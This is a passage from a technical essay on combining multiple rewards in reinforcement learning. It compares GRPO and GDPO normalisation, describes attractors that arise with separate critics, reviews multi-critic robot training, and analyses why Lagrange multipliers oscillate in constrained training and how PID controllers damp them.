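With the conditioned reward, the weight also started to work as intended. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong AIME responses with GRPO from 29.2% to 51.2%. GDPO with the conditioned reward reached 57.7% on AIME, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and only 12.3% of its responses were too long.

GRPO with a low weight on the conditioned reward was more accurate than GDPO with the ordinary length reward at any weight. So for accuracy, redefining the reward mattered at least as much as changing the normalisation. That GRPO setup also constrained length less, and some of its extra accuracy presumably came from longer responses.

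*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, reaches a similar conclusion from four attempts with variants of GDPO. It recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct, instead of normalising them alongside correctness. None of the four attempts beat a baseline that used a single reward gated this way. But one attempt crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against separate normalisation itself.

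### Separate normalisation changes the weights

In its lay summary of GDPO, NVIDIA objects that GRPO can give the same score to an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that adding rewards before normalising them maps many reward combinations to one advantage, whereas normalising them separately usually does not. But when accuracy and brevity have equal weights, giving NVIDIA's two responses the same score isn't an error, because those weights make them equally good. A developer who thinks the accurate one is better should give accuracy more weight.

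GDPO separates such responses by a rule that the developer did not choose. Consider two prompts with four responses each, and equal weights on correctness and brevity:

- On the harder prompt, one response is long and correct, two are short and wrong, and one is long and wrong. GDPO gives the long correct response +0.73 and each short wrong one +0.42.
- On the easier prompt, two responses are long and correct, one is short and wrong, and one is long and wrong. GDPO gives each long correct response +0.42 and the short wrong one +0.73.

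The preference reverses because GDPO gives extra credit for whichever success is rarer in the group. GRPO gives all of these responses +0.58 on both prompts. If a fraction q of a group earns a reward that is 0 or 1, normalising makes the gap between success and failure

1 / √(q(1 − q))

When GDPO normalizes a pass/fail reward, the gap between the scores for success and failure is 2 if half the responses succeed and 4.1 if 15 out of 16 do. A reward that the policy has nearly mastered can therefore have more influence than one it earns half the time. Suppose that half of 16 responses are correct and that only one response, which is correct, is too long. GDPO gives that response +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, a total of −2.87, while each short wrong answer gets −0.74. GDPO thus discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as a short wrong one, whereas GRPO, which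 normalizes the sum of the rewards, gives both −0.88.

Normalising each reward separately can cancel weights that the developer applied beforehand. *RVPO* (2026) describes training on medical questions with a list of yes-or-no criteria, some essential and some optional. If an optional criterion is worth 0.3 points and an essential one 1 point, separate normalisation puts both back on the same scale. The weights have an effect only if the developer applies them after normalising, as GDPO does. Even then, the effective weight on a reward is the chosen weight divided by the reward's standard deviation in that group, which changes from prompt to prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore calls GDPO "a form of implicit reward weighting".

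*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the influence of nearly mastered rewards. It keeps the separate normalisation but multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward in the batch as a fraction of its possible range. If the group of 16 is typical of its batch and γ = 1, the length weight falls to 1/16 and the correctness weight to 1/2. The long correct response then gets +0.26, so training encourages it. This method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, though the main results come from one training run per configuration. The same rule would be risky for safety. If 99% of responses are already safe, it reduces the safety weight to a hundredth, although the remaining 1% may be what the developer most wants to fix.

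### Other comparisons of GRPO and GDPO

GDPO's lead is less consistent in other groups' tests than in NVIDIA's own. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. Average pass rates under GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. In the ORPG comparison, GDPO was also only slightly ahead on helpfulness and safety.

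Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, report a much worse result for GDPO. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model to answer correctly and stay within a length limit. GDPO reduced its average accuracy from 25.8% to 13.4%, while a plain sum of the rewards raised it to 39.0%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 14.7% under GDPO and rose to 46.3% under the sum. Both models trained with GDPO met the length limit almost perfectly, so they seem to have learned brevity in a way that harmed their mathematics.

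The same experiments included a method that normalises each reward separately and averages the advantages without rescaling them across the batch. It reached 38.8% and 45.4%, close to the plain sum, so the collapse must involve the rescaling or some detail of the set-up, not just separate normalisation. In the team's tool-calling task, GDPO beat the plain sum on accuracy by about 1.7 points at both model sizes.

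DVAO itself weights each normalised advantage by the standard deviation of its reward. This cancels the division, so the formula reduces to

(weighted sum of the rewards − its group mean) / (weighted sum of the standard deviations)

DVAO and Hu and colleagues' CorrGRPO both keep GRPO's numerator. CorrGRPO changes only the denominator, replacing covariances with correlations so that a large-scale reward doesn't dominate it. Both methods give equal advantages to responses in the same group that have equal total rewards, which GDPO was designed to prevent. Yet each beat GDPO in its own tests. DVAO reached 42.2% and 47.5% in the mathematics experiment, and CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate at all four model sizes. These results suggest that the size of GRPO's updates is its more serious fault, and that treating equal totals alike does little harm.

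Merging rewards is a problem because a trivial difference in the totals can produce an update of ordinary size. Jiang and colleagues prove that adding rewards before normalising gives a larger average squared advantage than normalising each reward separately and averaging the resulting advantages, unless the rewards are perfectly correlated. They see this larger value as a cause of instability. However, GRPO's average squared advantage is 1 in any group whose scores vary, even with a single reward.

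### Discarding conflicted rollouts

In *GD2PO*, Liu and colleagues, a different group at Alibaba, start from GDPO's separate advantages and object to adding them. A response with +1.2 on one reward and −1.1 on another ends up with only 0.1, and they regard the cancellation as a loss of signal. Their method discards such responses before the update. The simpler version drops any response whose advantages have opposite signs. The other version calculates a consistency ratio:

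|w₁A₁ + w₂A₂| / (|w₁A₁| + |w₂A₂|)

With equal weights, the ratio in the example is 0.1/2.3, or about 0.04, compared with 1 for complete agreement. The method keeps a response only if its ratio is above a threshold, which was 0.8 in the main experiments and 0.5 in some others. At 0.8, it keeps a response with two opposing advantages only if one is more than nine times as large as the other. At 0.5, one must be more than three times as large. The method also multiplies each prompt's update by the fraction of responses it kept, so a prompt with many conflicts counts for less.

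The gains were consistent but small. With two rewards in a tool-calling task, the strict version beat the better of GRPO and GDPO by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points on three models. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 61.2% with GRPO, 61.6% with GDPO and 62.9% with the strict version, with standard deviations of one to two points over five runs. With three rewards, the ratio version scored highest on all three models, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. On helpfulness and safety, where the reward models used in training also produced the test scores, the strict version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from GDPO's 5.60 to 5.70. Increasing the responses per prompt from four to eight raised GDPO to 5.70 without any filter, and adding the filter raised it by only another 0.02.

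Cancellation is a weak reason to discard a response. Removing the response in the example changes little, because its net advantage of 0.1 already gives it almost no effect on the update. An advantage near zero is also correct if the weights express the trade-off the developer wants, since the response is about as good as the group's average. When Liu and colleagues trained on only the more conflicted half of the responses, accuracy was 0.9 points lower than when they trained on all of them, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

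The filter matters more when the rewards disagree about a response but one clearly outweighs the other. Suppose a correct answer is slightly too long and gets +1.7 for correctness and −0.3 for length. Its net advantage is a strong +1.4, but its ratio is 0.7, so both the strict version and a threshold of 0.8 discard it. They also discard a response that gets +0.5 for helpfulness and −2.5 for safety, because its ratio is 0.67. The filtered update therefore does nothing to discourage a response that the weighted sum would have strongly discouraged.

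Discarding these responses changes the objective. Suppose a developer gives correctness twice the weight of brevity, and a group contains two long correct answers and two short wrong ones. The weighted sum gives the correct answers +1 and the wrong ones −1. The strict version discards all four responses regardless of the weights. Either threshold also discards them, because the ratio is 1/3 for each. The policy therefore learns nothing from this prompt, even though the developer's weights clearly favor the correct answers.

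The filter is easier to justify when one of the rewards is only a rough proxy. In Alibaba's tool-calling task, the length reward favours longer reasoning, but a correct call with brief reasoning is hardly worse. Ignoring the disagreement may be sensible there, though lowering the weight on length would be more direct.

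## When two separate critics leave an agent stuck

The methods so far combine two signals as rewards, gradients or advantages. An agent can also keep a separate critic for each objective, add up their action values and take the action with the highest total. Action values are estimates of future reward, so they depend on what the agent does afterwards. If they are calculated for later actions that the agent won't take, it can fail to earn any reward on either objective.

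### Two goals and the option of waiting

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a small problem in which an agent can go to goal 1, go to goal 2, or wait. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and reaching either one ends the episode. The discount γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much. Critic 1 counts only goal 1, and critic 2 only goal 2.

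Suppose each critic calculates its values as if it would choose all the later actions itself.

1. Critic 1 gives 1 to goal 1 and 0 to goal 2, because the episode ends there.
2. It gives 0.9 to waiting, because the agent could still go to goal 1 on the next step.
3. Critic 2 gives 0 to goal 1, 1 to goal 2 and 0.9 to waiting.
4. The totals are 1 for each goal and 1.8 for waiting, so the agent waits.

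Nothing has changed on the next step, so the agent waits again, and keeps waiting forever. The figure of 1.8 would be correct only if the agent could reach both goals, which is impossible. Waiting once and then going to a goal is worth 0.9.

The two objectives compete here because the agent can reach only one goal. An ordinary trade-off would give it scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1), but waiting forever scores (0, 0), which is worse than either. An agent with a single critic trained on the sum of the rewards would go to a goal, so the problem is how the two critics' values were calculated and combined.

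For goals worth r₁ and r₂, waiting scores γ(r₁ + r₂), so the agent gets stuck if

γ > r₁ / (r₁ + r₂) and γ > r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

The agent waits when the discount is above a threshold, which is 0.5 for equal goals and 0.75 for goals worth 3 and 1. At a discount of 0.9, it therefore waits even in the second case, where one goal is clearly better. Changing the weights on the critics does little to help, because at 0.9 a developer would have to put more than 90% of the weight on one goal to make the agent move.

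### Why a coin toss does not help

The problem resembles the paradox of Buridan's ass, in which a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty cannot choose between food and water and dies. A tie-breaking rule such as a coin toss would save the donkey, but it would never apply to the agent, which prefers waiting by 1.8 to 1.

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. Their definition, for critics with values Q_j and weights w_j, is a state x where

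max_a Σ_j w_j Q_j(x, a) < γ Σ_j w_j max_a Q_j(x, a)

The left side is the highest total that any single action achieves. The right side is the discounted total if each critic's own top-rated action could be taken one step later. In the example, the two sides are 1 and 1.8. The left side has to exclude waiting, or both sides would be 1.8. The paper proves that a state is an attractor exactly when the agent would choose to stay there if it could.

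Occasional random actions would soon free the agent in the two-goal example, but they may not help in a maze. In another of the paper's examples, an agent stands against a wall with a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit has its own critic, which assigns a value of γ^d to a move that leaves the agent d steps from that fruit. Bumping into the wall keeps all three fruits two steps away and scores 3γ², or 2.43 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Stepping towards one fruit moves the agent away from the other two and scores γ + 2γ³, or 2.36, so the agent bumps into the wall indefinitely. If a random action carries it one step towards a fruit across open floor, eating the fruit then scores 1 + 2γ⁴, or 2.31, while stepping back scores 2.43. The agent therefore steps back instead of eating the fruit.

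A stuck agent can keep moving. In an earlier version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues place the agent in a two-by-two block of squares with eight fruits around it and no way to stand still. At a discount of 0.9, moving to another square inside the block scores 6.50 and eating an adjacent fruit scores 6.21, so the agent keeps moving between the four squares and never eats. The agent is following a stable set of preferences, unlike a policy whose priorities swing during training, though an observer might well call its behavior erratic.

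Attractors cannot occur if, for every critic, no action is worse than wasting a turn. Laroche and colleagues say this can be true of scheduling, because work on one job doesn't have to undo progress on another. If the episode in the two-goal example continued after the first goal, going to goal 1 would score 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which is more than waiting would score. Navigation tasks usually don't meet this condition, because a step towards one place is often a step away from another.

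Lowering the discount can also prevent attractors. When the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative, a discount of at most 1/(n − 1) rules them out, where n is the number of actions. That limit is one third for an agent that moves in four directions, though in the fruit examples the agent gets stuck only above one half. A lower discount also makes the agent more short-sighted. A fruit ten steps away is worth 0.35 at a discount of 0.9 but only about 0.0001 at 0.4.

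### What each critic assumes about later actions

Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions. They call the one above *egocentric*, because each critic's values assume that it will be in charge from the next step on. An *agnostic* critic assumes that all later actions will be random. An *empathic* critic assumes that the agent will take whichever action has the highest total. For a reward r_j now, the three calculations are:

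- Egocentric: r_j + γ × (critic j's highest value in the next state)
- Agnostic: r_j + γ × (critic j's average value in the next state)
- Empathic: r_j + γ × (critic j's value for the action the agent will actually choose)

In the two-goal example, each agnostic critic assigns waiting a value of 0.43, because a random agent may reach the wrong goal or waste more time. The total is 0.86, so the agent goes to a goal. With empathic critics, suppose the agent breaks the tie in favour of goal 1. Critic 1 then assigns waiting a value of 0.9, and critic 2 assigns it 0 because the agent is not going to goal 2. The total is 0.9, so the agent again moves.

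Agnostic values make an agent too cautious because they assume it will move at random. An agent that walks straight can cross a bridge safely, but a random walker might fall off, so an agnostic safety critic gives the bridge a low value. Empathic values, which assume the agent will follow its actual policy, also avoid this problem, and they lead to the best policy for the summed reward if every critic receives complete information about the situation. This guarantee doesn't hold when a critic receives only part of that information. For example, a critic that receives only the agent's distance from one fruit cannot predict the agent's next move, which may depend on a danger elsewhere.

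### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested the assumptions in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man from *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The player moves through an 11-by-11 maze with 76 open positions, 75 of which each have a 50% chance of holding a fruit. The player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 points for touching one of two randomly moving ghosts. A game lasts at most 300 steps. Collecting every fruit without touching a ghost would average 37.5 points, while random play scores about −80.

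The game has about 10²⁸ possible states, too many for a table of values. With one critic per fruit and per ghost, each table is small. A fruit critic needs 76 entries, one for each position of the player, and a ghost critic needs 76², or 5,776, one for each combination of player and ghost positions. About 40 critics are active at the start of a game.

| Assumption | Value of waiting (a goal is worth 1) | Result in Pac-Boy at a discount of 0.9 |
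|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.8 | Barely better than the weakest baseline |
| Agnostic | 0.86 | Fairly good, but rarely eats every fruit |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Near the best possible |

The egocentric player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, then dodged it well. With the discount factor lowered to 0.4, the same method scored close to the maximum and finished games about 20 turns sooner than the empathic player. Heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this game, so short-sightedness did little harm.

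A low discount makes a player more sensitive to noise in the rewards. The team added random errors to every critic's reward at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1. The empathic player at a discount of 0.9 did better with the larger errors than the egocentric player at 0.4 did with the smaller ones. At 0.4, a fruit five steps away is worth only 0.01, so even the smaller errors can obscure it. At 0.9, it is worth 0.59. The comparison changes both the discount and the assumption, but this is reasonable because an egocentric player would get stuck at the higher discount.

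Two deep networks that learned one combined value from pictures of the maze levelled off near 20 points. This result is weaker evidence for separate critics, because the designers had specified which fruit or ghost each critic should track, while the networks had to learn this from the pictures. A linear model with the same inputs as the critics scored even lower, so the inputs alone do not explain the difference.

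Egocentric values are also easy to learn, which helps explain why people use them. In a separate test on a five-by-five grid, the team trained a network on 1,000 example positions labelled with different kinds of value. The true optimal values would have led to better play if the network had learned them perfectly, but it learned the egocentric values more easily. That advantage disappeared as the discount approached 1 and attractors became dominant.

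Some objectives combine safely under the egocentric assumption. The earlier version of the paper reports very good play from a mixture of egocentric ghost critics and empathic fruit critics, even at a high discount. Ghosts push the player away rather than offering competing destinations, so ghost critics on their own do not create this kind of deadlock. The egocentric assumption helps near a ghost because the player can react to the danger on the next step.

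### An older result about adding action values

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of subagents, each with its own reward and its own learning process. Each subagent reports its action values to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. This gives the arbitrator more information than it would get if each subagent recommended a single action. If two subagents prefer different actions but both rate a third almost as highly, the arbitrator can identify that compromise only by comparing their values.

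Russell and Zimdars found that the result depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning updates a value using the highest-valued action in the next state. When each subagent runs Q-learning separately, its updates are based on the action with the highest value for that subagent, even if the agent takes a different one. This egocentric assumption makes the combined behaviour suboptimal. Sarsa updates a value using the action that the agent actually takes next. When every subagent runs Sarsa, the agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward.

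Laroche and colleagues give a short proof of why the second method works when every critic sees the full state. Let a* be the action with the highest total in the next state x′. With step size α, each critic makes the update

Q_j ← Q_j + α [ r_j + γ Q_j(x′, a*) − Q_j ]

Adding these updates across the critics, with r and Q as the totals, gives

Q ← Q + α [ r + γ Q(x′, a*) − Q ]

Since a* maximises the total, this is the update that a single Q-learning critic would make on the summed reward. The updates of egocentric critics do not add up to this one, because each critic uses a different next action.

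### When the values add up exactly

The same argument covers any policy, good or bad. Write Q^π for the action values under policy π. For rewards with weights w₁ and w₂,

Q^π(s, a) = w₁ Q₁^π(s, a) + w₂ Q₂^π(s, a)

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show that the separate critics' values add up to a single critic's value, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Suppose an agent in the two-goal example waits once and then picks a goal by coin toss. Each critic assigns that first wait a value of 0.45, and the total is 0.9, as it would be with a single critic. Both critics have to use the same discount and evaluate the same policy. Splitting the critic then changes how the agent learns but not which policy is best.

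PPO's value function evaluates the current policy, so giving each reward a separate value function does not create attractors. GRPO has no value function to split. The deadlock is therefore a risk mainly for agents that choose actions by adding up separately optimised values, as in Pac-Boy.

However, learned values contain errors, and splitting the critic by reward can make them worse. MacGlashan and colleagues split the critic in soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous control, and tested it on eight simulated tasks. The simplest version of the split critic did clearly worse than a single critic. Soft actor-critic keeps two copies of its critic and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. Taking the lower estimate separately for each reward overcorrects. If one copy estimates 5 and 2 for two rewards and the other estimates 3 and 4, both totals are 7, but the separate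 minimums add up to only 5. The team instead used all the estimates from whichever copy had the lower total. They also reconciled conflicting gradients from the critic's outputs. With both changes, the split critic slightly outperformed the single one overall.

They used separate critics mainly for diagnosis. In one task, a simulated two-legged robot has to cross obstacles, and early in training it often stood still. A beginner is much more likely to fall than to walk, so the penalty for falling dominated before the robot had learned that walking brought reward. Starting the weight on that penalty at 0.01 and gradually raising it to 1 sped up early progress. This was not an attractor, because the critics evaluated the policy actually in use. The critic for forward progress predicted almost no reward, and the robot received almost none. In an attractor, the critics predict rewards that never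 arrive. Comparing each critic's predictions with the rewards the agent later collects should therefore help to distinguish the two causes.

### Separate critics in robots

Robotics researchers have used separate critics mostly to keep one objective from dominating another. In *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a two-legged robot with a separate value estimate for each of six rewards, including step length, posture and motor effort. They replaced the egocentric update of an earlier design with one based on the shared policy's next action. Their full method, which also changed the weights during training, outperformed training on the summed reward.

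In *Multi-Critic Actor Learning*, which gave the method its name, Mysore and colleagues (2022) trained one policy to act in several distinct styles, including fighting styles for a video game. Using separate critics improved performance by up to 56% over a shared one. But each style was a separate task, so the separate critics mainly prevented interference between the tasks' value estimates, rather than resolving conflicts over what a single action should achieve.

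*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to competing rewards for the same behaviour. The team trained a four-legged robot with an arm to walk while moving its hand along a set path. Walking favours a level body, but tilting the body extends the arm's reach. The team sorted the rewards into three groups, for walking, arm control and foot timing, and gave each group its own critic. They normalised the three advantages separately, added them and used the sum to update one policy with PPO.

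With a single critic and the same rewards and weights, the robot tracked the arm's path slightly better than with three, but it never learned to walk and stood still when commanded to move. With three critics, it learned both to walk and to track the path. In simulation, its hand was on average 1.8 cm from a semicircular path while the robot stood and 3.6 cm while it walked. This controller also worked on a real robot.

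Here the robot stood still when trained with a single critic and moved when trained with separate critics, but the separate critics alone may not explain the difference. By the additivity result, three critics would have given the same update as one if all the value estimates were exact and the team had simply added the advantages. The difference must come from errors in the estimates or from the separate normalisation, which changes the effective weights as it does in GDPO.

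A second experiment points to normalisation. The team multiplied all the walking rewards, or all the arm rewards, by 5 or 10. The single-critic robot learned only the task with the larger rewards, while the multi-critic robot behaved much the same throughout. Separate normalisation would have this effect, since it cancels weights applied beforehand. This saves developers a good deal of tuning, but if they want to give walking priority, they have to apply a weight after normalisation.

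Emukpere, Wu and colleagues (2024) come closer to separating the two explanations in *SLIM*. They trained a robot arm with rewards for reaching a cube, for moving it in varied ways and for staying safe. With three critics and separately normalised advantages, the arm could lift the cube and carry it in many directions. With one critic trained on the plain sum of the rewards, it learned some lifting, but with less variety. When the rewards were normalised before being added, the arm with one critic mostly failed to lift the cube at all. Putting the rewards on a common scale was therefore not enough. But normalising rewards is not equivalent to normalising advantages, because a reward can vary a lot between situations and very little between the actions available in each one.

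Separate critics may also help when one reward arrives at almost every time step and another only occasionally. *BeamDojo* (2025) uses one critic for a humanoid robot's regular walking rewards and another for placing its feet on narrow footholds. *TactileStep* (2026) compared a similar split with a single critic, using the same reward terms and amount of training. The robot with two critics landed more softly on all six simulated terrains. Its peak force was 278 newtons on flat ground, compared with 307 for the single critic, and 321 going down stairs, compared with 580.

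*Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Yardımcı trained one humanoid robot with a combined critic and another with separate critics for walking and reaching. In the standing test, the robot with separate critics reached its targets 3.5 times as fast. But the test held both robots' fingers open, and the combined-critic robot had learned to move its own. When Yardımcı let it do so, the robot with separate critics was only 1.3 times as fast and made only about 1.1 times as many successful reaches per 1,000 steps. The robots also differed in their training tasks, reward weights and update rule, and each result came from a single training run, so even the remaining gap may have little to do with the critics.

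## Why training can swing between two objectives

The agent that kept moving between four squares without eating a fruit was following one fixed policy. Training can produce another kind of back-and-forth, in which the policy changes. For example, a robot may move more and hit more obstacles over several hundred updates, then hardly move, then become more active again. A developer can tell the two kinds apart by freezing the parameters. Back-and-forth movement within an episode continues under the frozen policy, as does a chatbot's switching between answers. A swing in training stops at the last update, and users get the behavior the policy had at that point.

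### What has to move

Gradient ascent on a fixed weighted sum can't go round in circles if its steps are small and exact. Let J(θ) be the weighted sum for a policy with parameters θ. Gradient ascent moves θ in the direction of ∇J, so J changes at the rate

dJ/dt = ∇J · dθ/dt = |∇J|²

This is positive until the gradient reaches zero, so the policy cannot cycle back to an earlier point, where J was lower. One of the two rewards can still fall for a while and then recover.

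The argument fails when the steps are large. In the earlier example of an answer x hundred words long, the equally weighted sum of the completeness and brevity rewards is highest at 100 words, and its gradient is −2(x − 1). At a step size of 0.1, each update closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 100 words. At a step size of 1, an answer that starts at 200 words alternates forever between 200 words and none. A single reward of −(x − 1)² would produce exactly the same jumps, so they aren't evidence of a conflict between objectives, even though these are the two lengths that maximise the completeness and brevity rewards. Noisy gradients also keep a policy moving, but irregularly.

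If training takes small, accurate steps, it will keep swinging only if the objective changes. A developer might train on completeness for a while and then on brevity, which pulls the answer's length towards 200 words and then towards zero. Retraining the reward model between rounds also changes the objective, as does recalculating the reward weights from each batch, which GDPO in effect does. The best-studied cause is a reward weight that is learned during training.

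### A penalty weight that training learns

In constrained training, the developer sets a limit on one objective instead of a weight. The task is to maximise the average reward J(π) while keeping the average cost J_C(π) at or below a limit d. The cost might count collisions or measure harm. The usual method combines the two into the Lagrangian,

J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

and updates the policy to increase it. It also updates λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

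λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C(π) − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, so its value is a running total of past violations. At any moment, the policy is training on an ordinary weighted sum with weight λ on the cost. Constrained training is therefore a search for the weight at which the policy just meets the limit. This removes one weakness of fixed weights, because a larger task reward can't permanently outweigh the penalty if λ keeps rising until the average cost comes down.

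The search can overshoot, even in the smallest possible case. Let the policy be a single number x, let the reward be x, and let the limit be x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1 with λ = 1. The updates are

dx/dt = 1 − λ and dλ/dt = α(x − 1)

Training starts at x = 1 and λ = 0, with α = 1. There is no penalty yet, so x rises past the limit and λ starts to grow. When λ reaches 1, x has reached 2 and stops rising. The violation is now at its largest, so λ keeps growing and pushes x back down. When x returns to 1, λ has reached 2, which is twice what it should be, and x keeps falling to 0 before λ is low enough to let it rise. The pair (x, λ) moves in a circle around the solution and never gets closer to it.

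At λ = 1 the Lagrangian has the same value for every x, so even the right weight does not keep the policy at x = 1. The same problem arose with a fixed weighted sum, where no weight made the even mixture of policies A and B the only optimum.

The table shows twelve steps of size 0.5. In the first pair of columns, both updates use the old values. In the second pair, x is updated first, and the update to λ uses the new x. The last pair adds a damping term.

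| Step | x (both at once) | λ | x (in turn) | λ | x (in turn, damped) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.69 | 1.63 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 0.75 | 2.03 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.44 | 1.93 | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.97 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 1.69 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 2.02 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
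| 7 | 0.77 | 3.17 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 8 | −0.31 | 3.06 | 0.19 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −1.34 | 2.40 | −0.02 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 10 | −2.04 | 1.23 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 11 | −2.16 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 12 | −1.66 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When both updates happen at once, the circle becomes an outward spiral, and only the rule that λ can't go below zero stops it from growing without end. Updating in turn keeps the swings at a steady size. Over those twelve steps, x averages 0.995, almost exactly at the limit, but it exceeds the limit in half of them. A developer who deploys the final policy may therefore deploy one that exceeds the limit.

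The damping term makes λ respond to the direction in which x is moving as well as to the size of the violation:

dλ/dt = α(x − 1) + β dx/dt

Differentiating the equation for x and substituting this in gives

d²x/dt² + β dx/dt + α(x − 1) = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with β as the friction. The plain method has β = 0. With β = 1, as in the table, λ stops growing while x is still falling toward the limit. By step 12, x is within 0.01 of the limit. In continuous time, x returns to the limit without dropping below it if β is at least 2√α.

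Raising α is a less effective remedy. It reduces the overshoot in x to 1/√α and speeds up the cycle, but the penalty λ still swings between 0 and 2, which is twice its proper value. At α = 100, x exceeds the limit by only 0.1, but λ swings ten times as often as at α = 1.

### Damping the multiplier in robots

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, gave the general form of this equation. For a parameter vector x, a loss f to minimise and a constraint g(x) = 0, the plain multiplier leads to

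ẍ + A ẋ + α g(x) ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

The dots are derivatives with respect to training time. The matrix A represents friction, which comes from the curvature of the loss and the constraint. In the smallest case both are linear, so A is zero. A reward that levels off adds some friction, as does a KL penalty, which explains why many constrained runs settle without help. Platt and Barr published the basic analysis in 1988. They proved that such a system converges if A is positive definite, but warned that it tends to oscillate on the way.

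The equation also predicts that the multiplier will peak a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Because the multiplier accumulates violations, it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit. In the middle columns of the table, x peaks at step 3 and λ at step 6, in a cycle of about twelve and a half steps. Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle lag in a simulated four-legged robot whose cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. A developer who logs both curves can look for this lag to check whether the multiplier is causing a swing.

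Control engineers would call the plain multiplier an integral controller. Their standard remedy is a PID controller, which adds a term proportional to the current error and another for its rate of change (the derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P · violation + K_I · accumulated violation + K_D · recent rise in cost)

The K_P term has the same effect as β above. It makes the multiplier depend on the current violation, so the multiplier's rate of change depends partly on that of x. The K_D term responds to rising costs before they reach the limit, but does not respond to falling ones.

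The team tested these controllers in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward by reaching goals and incurs a cost by touching hazards, which often lie on the way to the goal. With the plain multiplier, the cost either oscillated or overshot its limit and settled slowly in most of the environments. In one task with the four-legged robot, adding the proportional term removed the oscillation at all four cost limits tried, from 50 to 200, and kept the reward high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

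Speeding up the plain multiplier by raising K_I worked much as the small example predicts. The cost oscillations became smaller and quicker and eventually disappeared, but the robot earned less reward. The weight on the cost jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, which made the task harder to learn. With the proportional term and a moderate K_I, the weight stayed fairly steady. Across settings of K_I, the version with the proportional term reached combinations of high reward and low total violation that the plain multiplier never reached.

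Reward scale also matters. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, the multiplier that balances reward and cost also becomes ten times as large, and a controller tuned for the old scale takes much longer to reach it. The team fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, after which learning curves stayed nearly identical over a hundredfold range of reward scales. Equalising gradient lengths in GAPO was in effect a choice about how much each objective should count. In constrained training, the cost limit sets that balance, and rescaling only affects how smoothly training reaches it.

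### Momentum and newer controllers

Momentum, which keeps a parameter moving in its recent direction, speeds up much of ordinary training but makes the swings worse when applied to a sluggish multiplier. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) explain why in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. They prove that the common forms of momentum are special cases of their own controller, which combines an integral term with a proportional term based on a running average of past violations. Ordinary positive momentum corresponds to a negative proportional term, so it raises the multiplier more strongly when the violation is shrinking and less strongly when it is growing. In the spring equation, this amounts to negative friction.

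The controller was also tested on problems outside reinforcement learning. On a simple classification problem with a known solution, it was the only method compared that brought the multipliers to their correct values. But every method that didn't diverge classified the data perfectly, so a swinging multiplier doesn't always harm performance on the task.

Overshooting a constraint lowered accuracy somewhat in an image-recognition network that could keep at most 30% of the connections in each constrained layer. With a plain multiplier, one layer ended nearly 28 percentage points below its limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. Sohrabi and colleagues' controller kept every layer between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy was 86.2%. Resetting the multiplier to zero whenever a constraint was met gave 85.3%, but this requires knowing exactly when a constraint is met, which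 is difficult with noisy measurements.

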